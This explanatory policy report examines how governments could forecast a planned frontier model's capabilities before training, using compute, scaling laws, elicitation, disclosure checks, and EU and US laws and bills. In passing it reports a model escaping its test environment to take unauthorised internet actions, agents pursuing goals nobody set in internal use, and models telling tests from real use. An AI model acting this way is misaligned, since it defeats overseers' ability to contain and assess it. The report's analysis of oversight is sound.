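# Government forecasts of what a planned frontier AI model will be able to do

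## What a forecast before training has to answer

A government capability forecast is a public body's estimate, made before training begins, of what an AI model will be able to do. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems that anyone can build at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined them as models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Outside testers usually get access to such a model shortly before its release, and only because the developer chooses to give it, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described. A forecast would give the government a numerical estimate months earlier, when the developer can still change the plan for the model or the security around it.

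### How a developer makes a frontier model

The developer first plans the data, the number of chips and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of the adjustable numbers (parameters) that make up the model. In pretraining, which can take several months, training software adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting large amounts of data. Developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, to see how training is progressing. Post-training comes next and shapes both how the model behaves and how well it solves problems. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The developer then tests and releases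 the model. The final parameter values, called the weights, are stored in a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy.

A hypothetical developer has built Model A and plans a larger Model B. Pretraining is scheduled to run from 1 March 2027 to late June, followed by post-training in July and August. The company's engineers will get the model on 1 September and customers on 1 November. A forecast made before training must be finished by the end of February.

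### Why testing comes too late for some harms

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that merely possessing a frontier model or using it in-house can endanger outsiders. Frontier models would then differ from cars and toys, for which testing just before release makes sense because the danger begins when customers use them.

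Theft is the clearest case. A developer can respond to misuse by withdrawing the model from customers or cutting off staff access, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if training stops. Strong security therefore has to be in place before the weights are worth stealing. For Model B, that could mean spring 2027, when the first capable checkpoints appear.

A forecast also has to cover how the company will use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes this internal deployment as a key source of both benefit and risk, with little sign of any governance. A few employees might use a powerful model for their own ends, or the model, working as an agent on the company's research, might pursue goals that nobody gave it. Regulators are poorly placed to notice either. A public release gives them an occasion to check a model, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI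 Regulation* (2026) points out that a system in internal use can change without one. A model that helps to build its successor also blurs the line between research and operation, on which legal duties often depend.

The remaining harm arises during training itself. METR raised this possibility in early 2025, and by September 2026 it had happened. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that a model OpenAI was still training and evaluating had got out of its closed test environment and taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, had already concluded in July that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", in a post quoted by Axios.

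*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, describes three tiers of tests. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual work take another week or two, and the deepest tests, in which full teams of experts attack the model, can take several weeks. If testers received Model B on 1 September and needed every tier, they would finish sometime in October. By then, the engineers would have been using the model for weeks, and its weights would have existed since June. This schedule also assumes more time than some testers get, since some told Axios that they now have days where they used to have weeks.

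Testing checkpoints during the run narrows the gap, and both UK AISI and Anderljung and colleagues favour it, but it can only reveal an ability that the model already has. For example, OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and then tightened monitoring of the model, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A forecast is meant to inform this second kind of decision, about whether to start a run and under what protection, but OpenAI made it alone and on its own evidence.

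### What compute can and cannot settle

Training compute is an important fact about a planned run that is available early, because runs are so expensive that developers calculate it carefully in advance. It is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Model B will use 200,000 newer chips, each averaging 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for ten million seconds, or 116 days. Its training will therefore use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the 10²⁷ that Model A took.

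Lawmakers have therefore used compute to decide which models deserve attention, as the EU's AI Act does with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Model A exceeds that threshold by a factor of 100 and Model B by a factor of 500, but the threshold does not show what Model B can do that Model A cannot.

Compute is an input, connected to danger by three loose links. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, which is its average error on the training objective. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. The first link is the strongest. Researchers describe it with scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models that relate error or score to size, data or compute. Suppose the part of the error that training can still remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Five times the compute then cuts that part by about 8%, because 5^−0.05 is roughly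 0.92. A developer can predict that reduction quite well and still not know whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network.

Ability on particular tasks can also jump. Anderljung and colleagues cited sudden gains in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Some researchers had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and said they would vanish if graders gave credit for partial success. Anderljung and colleagues partly agreed, but replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether an intruder gets in, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure will predict them.

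Post-training makes a model's capabilities even harder to predict from pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model by up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more compute. Yet they recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training then used so little, usually around 1% of the pretraining amount. That count leaves out post-training, which now supplies a growing share of the improvement. However, they proposed a compute threshold only as a first filter to select models for closer study, which would then determine what safeguards those models need.

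### The starting point in 2023

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* on which planned models the law should cover, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that there was "no rigorous method for reliably determining, ex ante, whether a planned model" would have broad and sufficiently dangerous abilities. As stopgaps, they suggested that a regulator could cover every model above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, or every model likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. They acknowledged a weakness in the second option, since a new algorithm or a better dataset might make a model more dangerous than its size suggests. They still wanted developers to predict abilities from small-scale experiments before each training run, and they called better prediction crucial for well-aimed policy.

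They denied only that a method can reliably determine the answer. A body that gives some models a 30% chance of being dangerous, and is right about 30% of the time, has not determined whether any one model will be dangerous, but it has given the government something to act on.

Research since then has made more progress towards such probabilities than towards certainty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, repeats the 2023 diagnosis that overall loss is predictable before training, but abrupt transitions break the extrapolation for individual abilities. It also reports a 2024 law by Snell and colleagues that uses only small models to predict whether an ability will have emerged in models with up to four times more compute. This is real progress, but the range is too short to cover Model B, which has five times the compute of Model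 A.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a given set of fine-tuning data (data for a short period of extra training) will make a model misbehave in a particular way. Before the training takes place, one of its methods combines several signals, including how often weaker models developed the same fault, into a calibrated probability. Leading language models were not naturally good at making these predictions when simply asked. A frontier forecast would cover a much larger training run and predict ability rather than misbehaviour. The useful precedent is the form of the output, a probability that someone can later check against the outcome.

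### Turning the question into one that someone can score

A forecast question can be scored only if it specifies a test with a pass mark, how the model will be run, and a date. "How capable will Model B be?" specifies none of these, so almost any result would fit the answer "very capable".

The pass mark should represent an ability that matters. UK AISI uses the term "capability threshold" for a specific ability that points to potentially severe risk, that evaluators could test for, and that should trigger action. An example is the ability to carry out, without help, an intrusion that would take an expert a month. Elicitation is the way testers run the model, including the prompting, tools and extra computation they use to draw out its best performance. A model may fail if it has to describe an attack in a single reply, but succeed if it has a command line, a record of its errors and twenty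 attempts.

For Model B, the question might be how likely it is to complete at least half of a secret set of 40 network intrusion tasks by 1 September 2027. Each task takes a skilled person about 160 hours. Testers may fine-tune the model, give it agent software and standard hacking tools, and allow it up to 20 attempts per task. A model that just reaches the pass mark has a time horizon of 160 hours, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. Model A's time horizon under the same conditions is 40 hours.

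To see how much the conditions matter, suppose a forecaster's central estimate for Model B is 120 hours, with about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between half and double that. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve when one counts in doublings, the probability of passing is

P = Φ(log₂(m ÷ 160) ÷ s)

where m is the central estimate in hours, s is the uncertainty in doublings (here 1) and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose also that plain prompting would halve the central estimate, and that another year of better tools and methods would double it. These are placeholder figures.

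| Elicitation | Date | Central estimate | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, as in the question | 1 September 2027 | 120 hours | 34% |
| One attempt, plain prompt, command line only | 1 September 2027 | 60 hours | 8% |
| Full, with a further year's methods | 1 September 2028 | 240 hours | 72% |

All three rows describe the same weights. Someone who quotes 8% and someone who quotes 72% may agree entirely about the training run.

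Which row a government should care about depends on the harm. For harm from use inside the company, the relevant elicitation methods are those its engineers have, and the relevant date is the day they get the model. A thief can retrain the stolen weights, remove the refusals and keep the file for years while methods improve, so the last row fits theft better. For harm during training, even 1 September is too late, so the question should name a checkpoint.

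Even the best-worded question leaves some uncertainty. UK AISI concedes that its elicitation needs much more work before it could claim to come close to the most a determined user might get from a model. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A "no" on 1 September may therefore mean that Model B lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and the forecaster gets the same score either way.

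### Three jobs for a government body

The developer will usually have its own forecast. A government body could respond to it in three quite different ways, and it is not always clear which one a proposal involves.

In a review, the body reads the developer's forecast and judges the reasoning. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) provide a basis for this in *Declare and Justify*, arguing that regulation should require developers to state and defend the main assumptions behind their evaluations, including those behind forecasts of future models. They also thought that many of these assumptions could not yet be well justified, so a reviewer might often have to report that the case is incomplete. Review needs the fewest staff, but the body does not produce its own forecast.

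In a *rerun*, the body repeats the developer's calculation with the same data and method. This exposes slips and, if the body receives the full record, results that the developer left out. It does not expose a mistake in the method. If the developer got 8% by assuming plain prompting, a rerun would give 8% again.

A public body that *forecasts independently* chooses its own test, elicitation and method and arrives at its own probability, the regulator's forecast. Only this job gives the government a number that does not depend on the developer's judgement, though the body still relies on the developer for the facts of the plan. It is the most expensive job and the easiest to do badly. A developer can fit its curves to years of private experiments, and a public body with less data may well be less accurate. Its forecast can still be useful if its errors differ from the developer's.

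## Proposals and laws that would give a government body this role

### A licence that depends on a forecast

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed licensing system for frontier models in the United States. Developers would have to forecast a model's capabilities to get permission to train it. The system is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft in stages, approving each stage before the manufacturer can start the next. A new agency in the Department of Energy would do the same for AI.

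The developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. It must apply for authorisation to train any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the agency may also require an application for a smaller model if its design or projected capabilities are unusual. The application describes the architecture, the training data, the number of operations planned for each stage of training, and the safety and security measures. It also predicts the model's performance at successive checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction. The developer has to support these predictions with scaling laws, results from earlier models or other arguments. A board of agency officials and independent machine learning experts examines the application and can demand any information it needs. If the board cannot verify that the arguments are reasonable, it will probably refuse authorisation.

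The forecast also determines how well the developer must protect the training run. A more capable model is more attractive to thieves, so the developer must train it in a data centre that can withstand better-resourced attackers. The safety measures must still work if the model turns out to be somewhat more capable than predicted. All of these security and safety measures must be in place when training starts.

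During the run, the developer tests each checkpoint against its predictions. For Model B, it might have predicted in February that a checkpoint saved on 1 May would have a time horizon of 50 hours, with an expected range of 35 to 70. If the tests give 90 hours, the developer has to revise its later estimates, and a much higher estimate for September would lead to stricter security. The board can also pause the run if it probably would not have authorised training based on the revised forecast.

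*Certified Safe* argues that developers would have good reason to predict accurately, because a forecast that is too high makes them pay for unnecessary protection and one that is too low risks a pause. But a developer that forecasts low avoids a certain expense and only risks a pause. Suppose Model B's developer privately believes the model has a 34% chance of crossing the threshold, and admitting this would oblige the company to buy better security. If it reports a lower figure, it saves that money and faces a pause only if the model does cross. On average, understating the risk is cheaper unless a pause costs about three times as much as the security (1 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 2.9). If the company's private figure were 8%, the pause would have to cost more than twelve times as much. The calculation also assumes that the board always notices when a model crosses the threshold. A developer could make that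 less likely by asking for wide tolerance ranges, which the proposal accepts for particularly novel models.

In this scheme the board reviews the developer's forecast but does not have to make its own. It would have the plan, the data and the inspection powers needed to make one, so it would mostly need to add staff and a method. Without an independent forecast, a developer whose method looks reasonable but is wrong could still get its authorisation. *Certified Safe* also allows that a first version of the regime might approve models only before sale, and add approval before training once models become more obvious targets for theft.

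### Notice and rebuttal in the European Union

EU law already requires notice of some planned training runs. Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which includes any model with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

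Under Article 52, the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters most for a forecast because, according to the Act's preamble, companies reserve computing power well in advance and so can know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that providers should estimate the total computing power before a large pretraining run begins.

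Model B would pass 10²⁵ FLOP less than six hours into its run. If the company approved the plan on 11 January 2027, it would therefore have to notify the Commission by 25 January, five weeks before training starts.

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the systemic-risk class. The guidelines let the provider rely on expected capabilities, such as predicted benchmark scores, as well as measured ones. A Commission official may therefore have to decide whether a company's forecast for an untrained model is credible, which is probably the closest that current law comes to the function described here.

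The procedure is still some way from giving the Commission this role, because it brings in the wrong forecasts. A company planning a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and expecting performance well behind the leading models, has grounds to contest its model's classification. Model B's developer is trying to build one of the most advanced models in the world and has nothing to gain from submitting a forecast, so it probably wouldn't submit one. The Commission would therefore examine predictions for the weaker models above the threshold but receive only a compute estimate for the strongest. Even in a contested case, it decides only whether the model belongs in the class, so it never has to state how likely the model is to have any particular capability.

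The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the amount of compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A developer knows the first three before training, but the Act sets out no method for predicting a model's capabilities from them.

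Once a model is in the class, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. But the developer of Model B does not need the Commission's permission to begin training, and Articles 51 and 52 do not let the Commission postpone the run while it considers the notification.

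Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions to the Commission's AI Office. The office therefore receives a capability forecast, but the forecast comes from the company and covers its future models in general rather than one planned training run.

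In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in a package known as the digital omnibus, which was before EU legislators in 2026. The amendments mainly postpone duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and do not change the notification and rebuttal procedure.

### The American reports that ended in 2025

The United States briefly required companies to report planned training runs to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to describe their current and planned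 training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of attack tests by experts.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to declare any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the department. Under that timetable, Model B would have appeared in the report due on 15 October 2026, four and a half months before training, if its developer had planned the run by then. A European notification would probably arrive much later.

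The department would have known about the run and could have asked about it. However, neither the order nor the draft rule required officials to assess what the model would be able to do, or gave them power to stop or delay the training. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that no existing model had passed the threshold, so there was also little to report at first. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

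California's SB 1047, proposed at about the same time, would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol and the means to shut a covered model down fully before starting to train it, according to LegiPlex's summary. An early version came closer to requiring a forecast. It would have exempted a developer from most of the duties if the developer determined in advance that the model would not have hazardous capabilities and certified this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Later versions dropped the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

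The state laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, instead focus on published safety frameworks and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that these laws impose duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered the companies that supply computing power. A supplier is one of the few outsiders who could check a developer's plan by confirming the size of the training run.

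### Which of the new federal proposals act before training

Several proposals before Congress would give a federal body power over frontier models. A 2025 bill would have set up an evaluation programme involving the Energy Department. Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have had to hand over code, training data, weights and architecture on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Most of that material would be equally useful for forecasting, but the programme was meant to evaluate systems rather than plans. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that three leading senators were negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models in September 2026. Companies could challenge a block in federal court.

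Three other bills are more detailed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would allow the government to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing and how early the government can act. The table also includes the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

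| Proposal | Earliest step | Who tests | Main government powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Report before or at deployment | Licensed private verifiers | Fines, emergency power to block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Private verifiers | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on growth, which could apply before training | Government evaluators inside the company | Limits on growth, power to block release, emergency halt |
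| Amodei's principles | Company's risk assessment when training begins | Agencies or private bodies that they license | Power to block release, internal use or training |

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, mentions the start of training only in its definitions. Under the July text, *The Frontier Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Model B's developer already qualifies because of Model A. But the report on a new model's capabilities and risks is due only before or at deployment, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the same office. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models in internal use. The regulator could therefore learn of Model B in September 2027, when the engineers get it, but not in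 February. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, described the bill as essentially about visibility, with an emergency power added.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It has the strictest control on release, since developers could not release an advanced model to the public without approval. A developer could still train Model B and use it internally before applying, so this form of licensing leaves the period between March and November 2027 largely uncovered.

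Under the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The bill would also allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to make companies specify and keep to bounds on the "rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues singled this out as the first provision in any bill to deal directly with the pace of progress.

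A limit on capabilities would create a need for forecasts, although the published descriptions of the bill do not mention any. Suppose CAISI allowed each new model at most three times the time horizon of the last one. Model A's time horizon is 40 hours, so Model B's limit would be 120 hours. This is also the central estimate used above, so the developer would have an even chance of breaking the rule if it carried out its plan. The developer would want to know this risk before spending the money, and CAISI would want to know whether to believe the developer's estimate.

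A limit on inputs would not require anyone to predict a model's abilities. If CAISI allowed at most three times the training compute, the plan for Model B would break the rule because it calls for a fivefold increase. Such a limit is much easier to enforce, but a developer could comply with it and still produce a far more capable model through better algorithms or post-training.

The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs wrote in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the Secretary could use it to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A 34% chance that a model will have a dangerous ability in six months would probably not meet that description. Hashim and colleagues reported that the power would be available almost at once, while most of the other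 measures would wait 18 months. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, those measures would not start until June 2028, seven months after Model B reaches customers.

Amodei's principles are the most explicit about training. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. As Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block internal training that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials could stop a run partway through based on checkpoint tests, but to block it before it starts, they would need a forecast showing that the planned model would be too dangerous. Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or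 secretive decisions, so an agency would have to be able to explain how it arrived at its forecast.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, called for tests, published safety frameworks, regular risk reports and independent evaluators, but its summary of recommendations did not tie any duty to the start of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that by November the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of alignment. The case shows that a developer can act on its expectations about a model before training it, and that a six-week delay is commercially tolerable for at least one company. At present, developers make such decisions themselves. Anthropic chose the length of this delay and will decide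 whether to extend it.

Under Amodei's list of principles, the company would still do the assessment at the start of training. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the finished model, and evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee. They could see the plan for the next training run and would be well placed to forecast its results, but forecasting is not part of their role under the principles.

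### What governments do now

UK AISI has probably done more public testing of frontier models than any other government body, and its Frontier AI Trends Report records what existing models can do. The first edition, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, the leading models would go from 40-hour to 160-hour tasks in sixteen months. However, the institute says in the report that it is not trying to make predictions, and an industry-wide trend would not give a probability for Model B.

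At the end of November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A letter can influence how urgently a prime minister legislates or how much the government spends on defence against hacking, but it cannot require a company to improve its data centre's security by March.

The institute also works with developers by agreement and has no legal power to obtain the plan for a training run. *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report of November 2026, observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public body and the company disagree in their assessments. If UK AISI put the chance of Model B crossing the threshold at 34% and the developer put it at 8%, the developer could still go ahead. The institute has more staff and testing experience than most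 governments could assemble quickly, but these would not solve this problem.

American practice has moved towards controlling releases. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's pre-release approval would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reviewers and auditors may well learn about future training runs, but their formal task is to examine existing models and safety practices.

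No government is publicly known to forecast the capabilities of specific planned runs. An intelligence agency could be doing so in secret, and officials who talk to developers every week presumably have private expectations about the next model. These expectations do not bind developers, and outsiders cannot check whether they were right. The European Commission comes closest to having a legal basis for a forecast, because providers must already notify it of a run like Model B and it may assess their predictions. It would still need a reason to ask for predictions about the strongest models and a duty to produce its own.

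## What the developer must disclose, and how to check it

In January, officials would learn from a European notification that Model B's developer plans to use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would learn little else. That figure no longer supports a fair first guess at the model's abilities, although it would have a few years ago. A government body that wants to make its own forecast therefore has to ask the developer for more information, and it needs a way to check the answers.

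### Why compute and architecture predict less than they used to

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that when most gains came from larger pretraining runs, a regulator could use scaling laws to predict roughly what kind of advance a run would bring. But by January 2025, the latest large runs had reportedly disappointed several leading companies. They were turning to "reasoning" models, which spend more computation on a problem before answering, and to training data written by other models. A figure for pretraining compute does not capture either change.

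OpenAI has since published relevant internal measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss on text that a model has not seen, where lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Anyone who had forecast GPT-5.2's abilities from its pretraining loss alone would have expected a model close to GPT-4.

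Knowing the architecture would not have helped much. Reinforcement learning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their arrangement, so two models with the same architecture and pretraining can have very different capabilities.

Pretraining still matters, though. OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, so a forecaster who dismissed pretraining at the end of 2025 would have made the opposite mistake. Caputo had allowed for pretraining to become important again. A forecaster needs recent data on both stages because their relative importance changes from one generation of models to the next.

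A developer could also disclose the loss it expects. Unlike a compute figure, this would reflect better training methods, which lower the loss. But Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reported that OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal source code, which outsiders do not have. Companies also split text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. For Model B, the useful disclosure would be its expected loss on the test set the developer used for Model A.

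### What each input changes in the forecast

For Model B, the forecaster's central estimate is 120 hours, with an uncertainty of one doubling in either direction. New information can move the estimate or narrow the uncertainty.

The forecast starts from training compute, the only one of these inputs that a bare notification is sure to contain. The developer's detailed plan adds the number of active parameters, which are the ones the model uses to process a given token (a word or part of a word). Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. With the same compute, a developer can train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. Caputo points out that returns diminish when the ratio of model size to data is far from the best one, so such a plan lowers the estimate. However, a smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can make more attempts at a task for the same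 money.

Suppose Model B will have 4 trillion active parameters and train on 210 trillion tokens. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's total stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models at the time used about 15 trillion. A forecaster should ask where Model B's 210 trillion tokens will come from. If the developer plans to repeat text, the model will probably learn less than it would from the same amount of new text. The mix of data also affects which dangers to look for. For example, biological sequence data could point to abilities with both medical and military uses (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). For the question about network intrusions, the forecaster would look for source code and records of past attacks.

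If other models write part of the training data, the forecaster has to know which models and how much they wrote, because a new model can learn from a stronger model's worked solutions while its compute total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. The new model can also pick up faults from other models' outputs. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's outputs, including as training data or to grade other models.

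The plan should also give the compute for post-training. Model B's 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP covers only the 116 days of pretraining. If the same chips ran at the same rate throughout July and August, they would add 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than half the pretraining total. The true figure would probably be lower, since chips tend to work less efficiently in reinforcement learning. The content of post-training matters too, because a month of training on breaking into networks would raise the estimate for the intrusion tasks far more than a month of training on polite conversation.

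The last item in the plan is the tools and computation the model will have when people use it. For Model B, these are the agent software and the budget per task that engineers will have on 1 September. Without these details, the forecaster may assume a single attempt with a plain prompt and forecast 8% instead of 34%.

Everything else comes from the developer's internal experiments. To measure algorithmic efficiency, a developer can train small models with the old method and the new one and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the new method needs half as much, Model B's fivefold increase in compute becomes a tenfold increase in effective compute. This gain could change the forecast more than anything in the notification, and nobody can calculate it from the number of chips. Caputo warns that making researchers register breakthrough ideas with the government would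 be a heavy burden, and that officials would struggle to know which ideas to ask for. A forecaster needs only the size of the gain and the scale at which the developer measured it. But a method that halves the compute at small scale may save much less in a full run, and an outsider who does not know the method will find it hard to judge how much it will save.

Small trial runs help narrow the uncertainty. The developer trains a series of small models under the new plan and extrapolates the trend to full size. If the results halved the forecaster's uncertainty and left the central estimate at 120 hours, the probability of crossing the threshold would fall from 34% to 20%. A developer whose model is likely to stay below the threshold therefore has a reason to share its records. The forecaster also needs the records of abandoned runs, because a trend fitted only to successful runs looks steadier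 than it is.

The final input is how much of the developer's research AI carries out. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reported Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, the year of Model B's run. If AI agents design and run most of the company's experiments, its post-training methods in August may be much better than the ones it planned in February. That possibility raises the central estimate somewhat and widens the uncertainty a great deal. This input has no agreed unit. The best evidence is probably the share of experiments that agents complete without help and how fast the company's algorithmic efficiency has improved over the past six months.

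### Checking the answers

Compute is the easiest item to check, because the forecaster can calculate it in two ways. One uses the model and the data. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections, so

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A training run with one trillion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens, about an eighth the size of Model B's, needs 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

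The other calculation uses the hardware. Suppose that the developer lists 100,000 chips with a top speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a utilisation of 35% (the share of the top speed that the chips achieve on average) and 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. That comes to

10⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two results agree to within 1%. Even a gap of 10 or 20% would not mean much, because the formula leaves out some operations and nobody knows the utilisation exactly before the run.

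Model B passes the same test. Its parameters and tokens give 5.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and its chips give 5 × 10²⁷. If the developer had listed only 70 trillion tokens, the model would need 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the chips could supply three times that. The reason may be innocent, such as a lot of time set aside for breakdowns. The developer may be training on the same text three times and have counted it once. Or it may be planning a larger model than it declared, or a long stretch of reinforcement learning that it left out, and either would raise the forecast.

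If there is too little hardware for the declared model, the developer could be planning to use a second data centre, a longer training run, or coarser arithmetic, which lets the chips do more operations a second.

A developer that wants to deceive can change both sides of the comparison until they match. The forecaster therefore needs at least one figure from someone else, such as the company that rents out the chips or supplies the electricity. If each of Model B's 200,000 chips draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs about 400 megawatts. An 800-megawatt supply could power much more than the declared run. Belfield proposes that developers report the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of each cluster, and notes that outsiders can often see the energy source in satellite data.

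Belfield also suggests comparing the dates, compute, amount of data and expected capability with one another. Given scaling laws, these should be in proportion, and a mismatch should prompt questions. This works well for the first three. Expected capability is now harder to compare, because an honest developer that plans heavy post-training will predict more capability than you would expect from its pretraining figures. The forecaster should ask for an explanation before assuming an error.

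The other inputs need different checks, most of which require access to the company's records.

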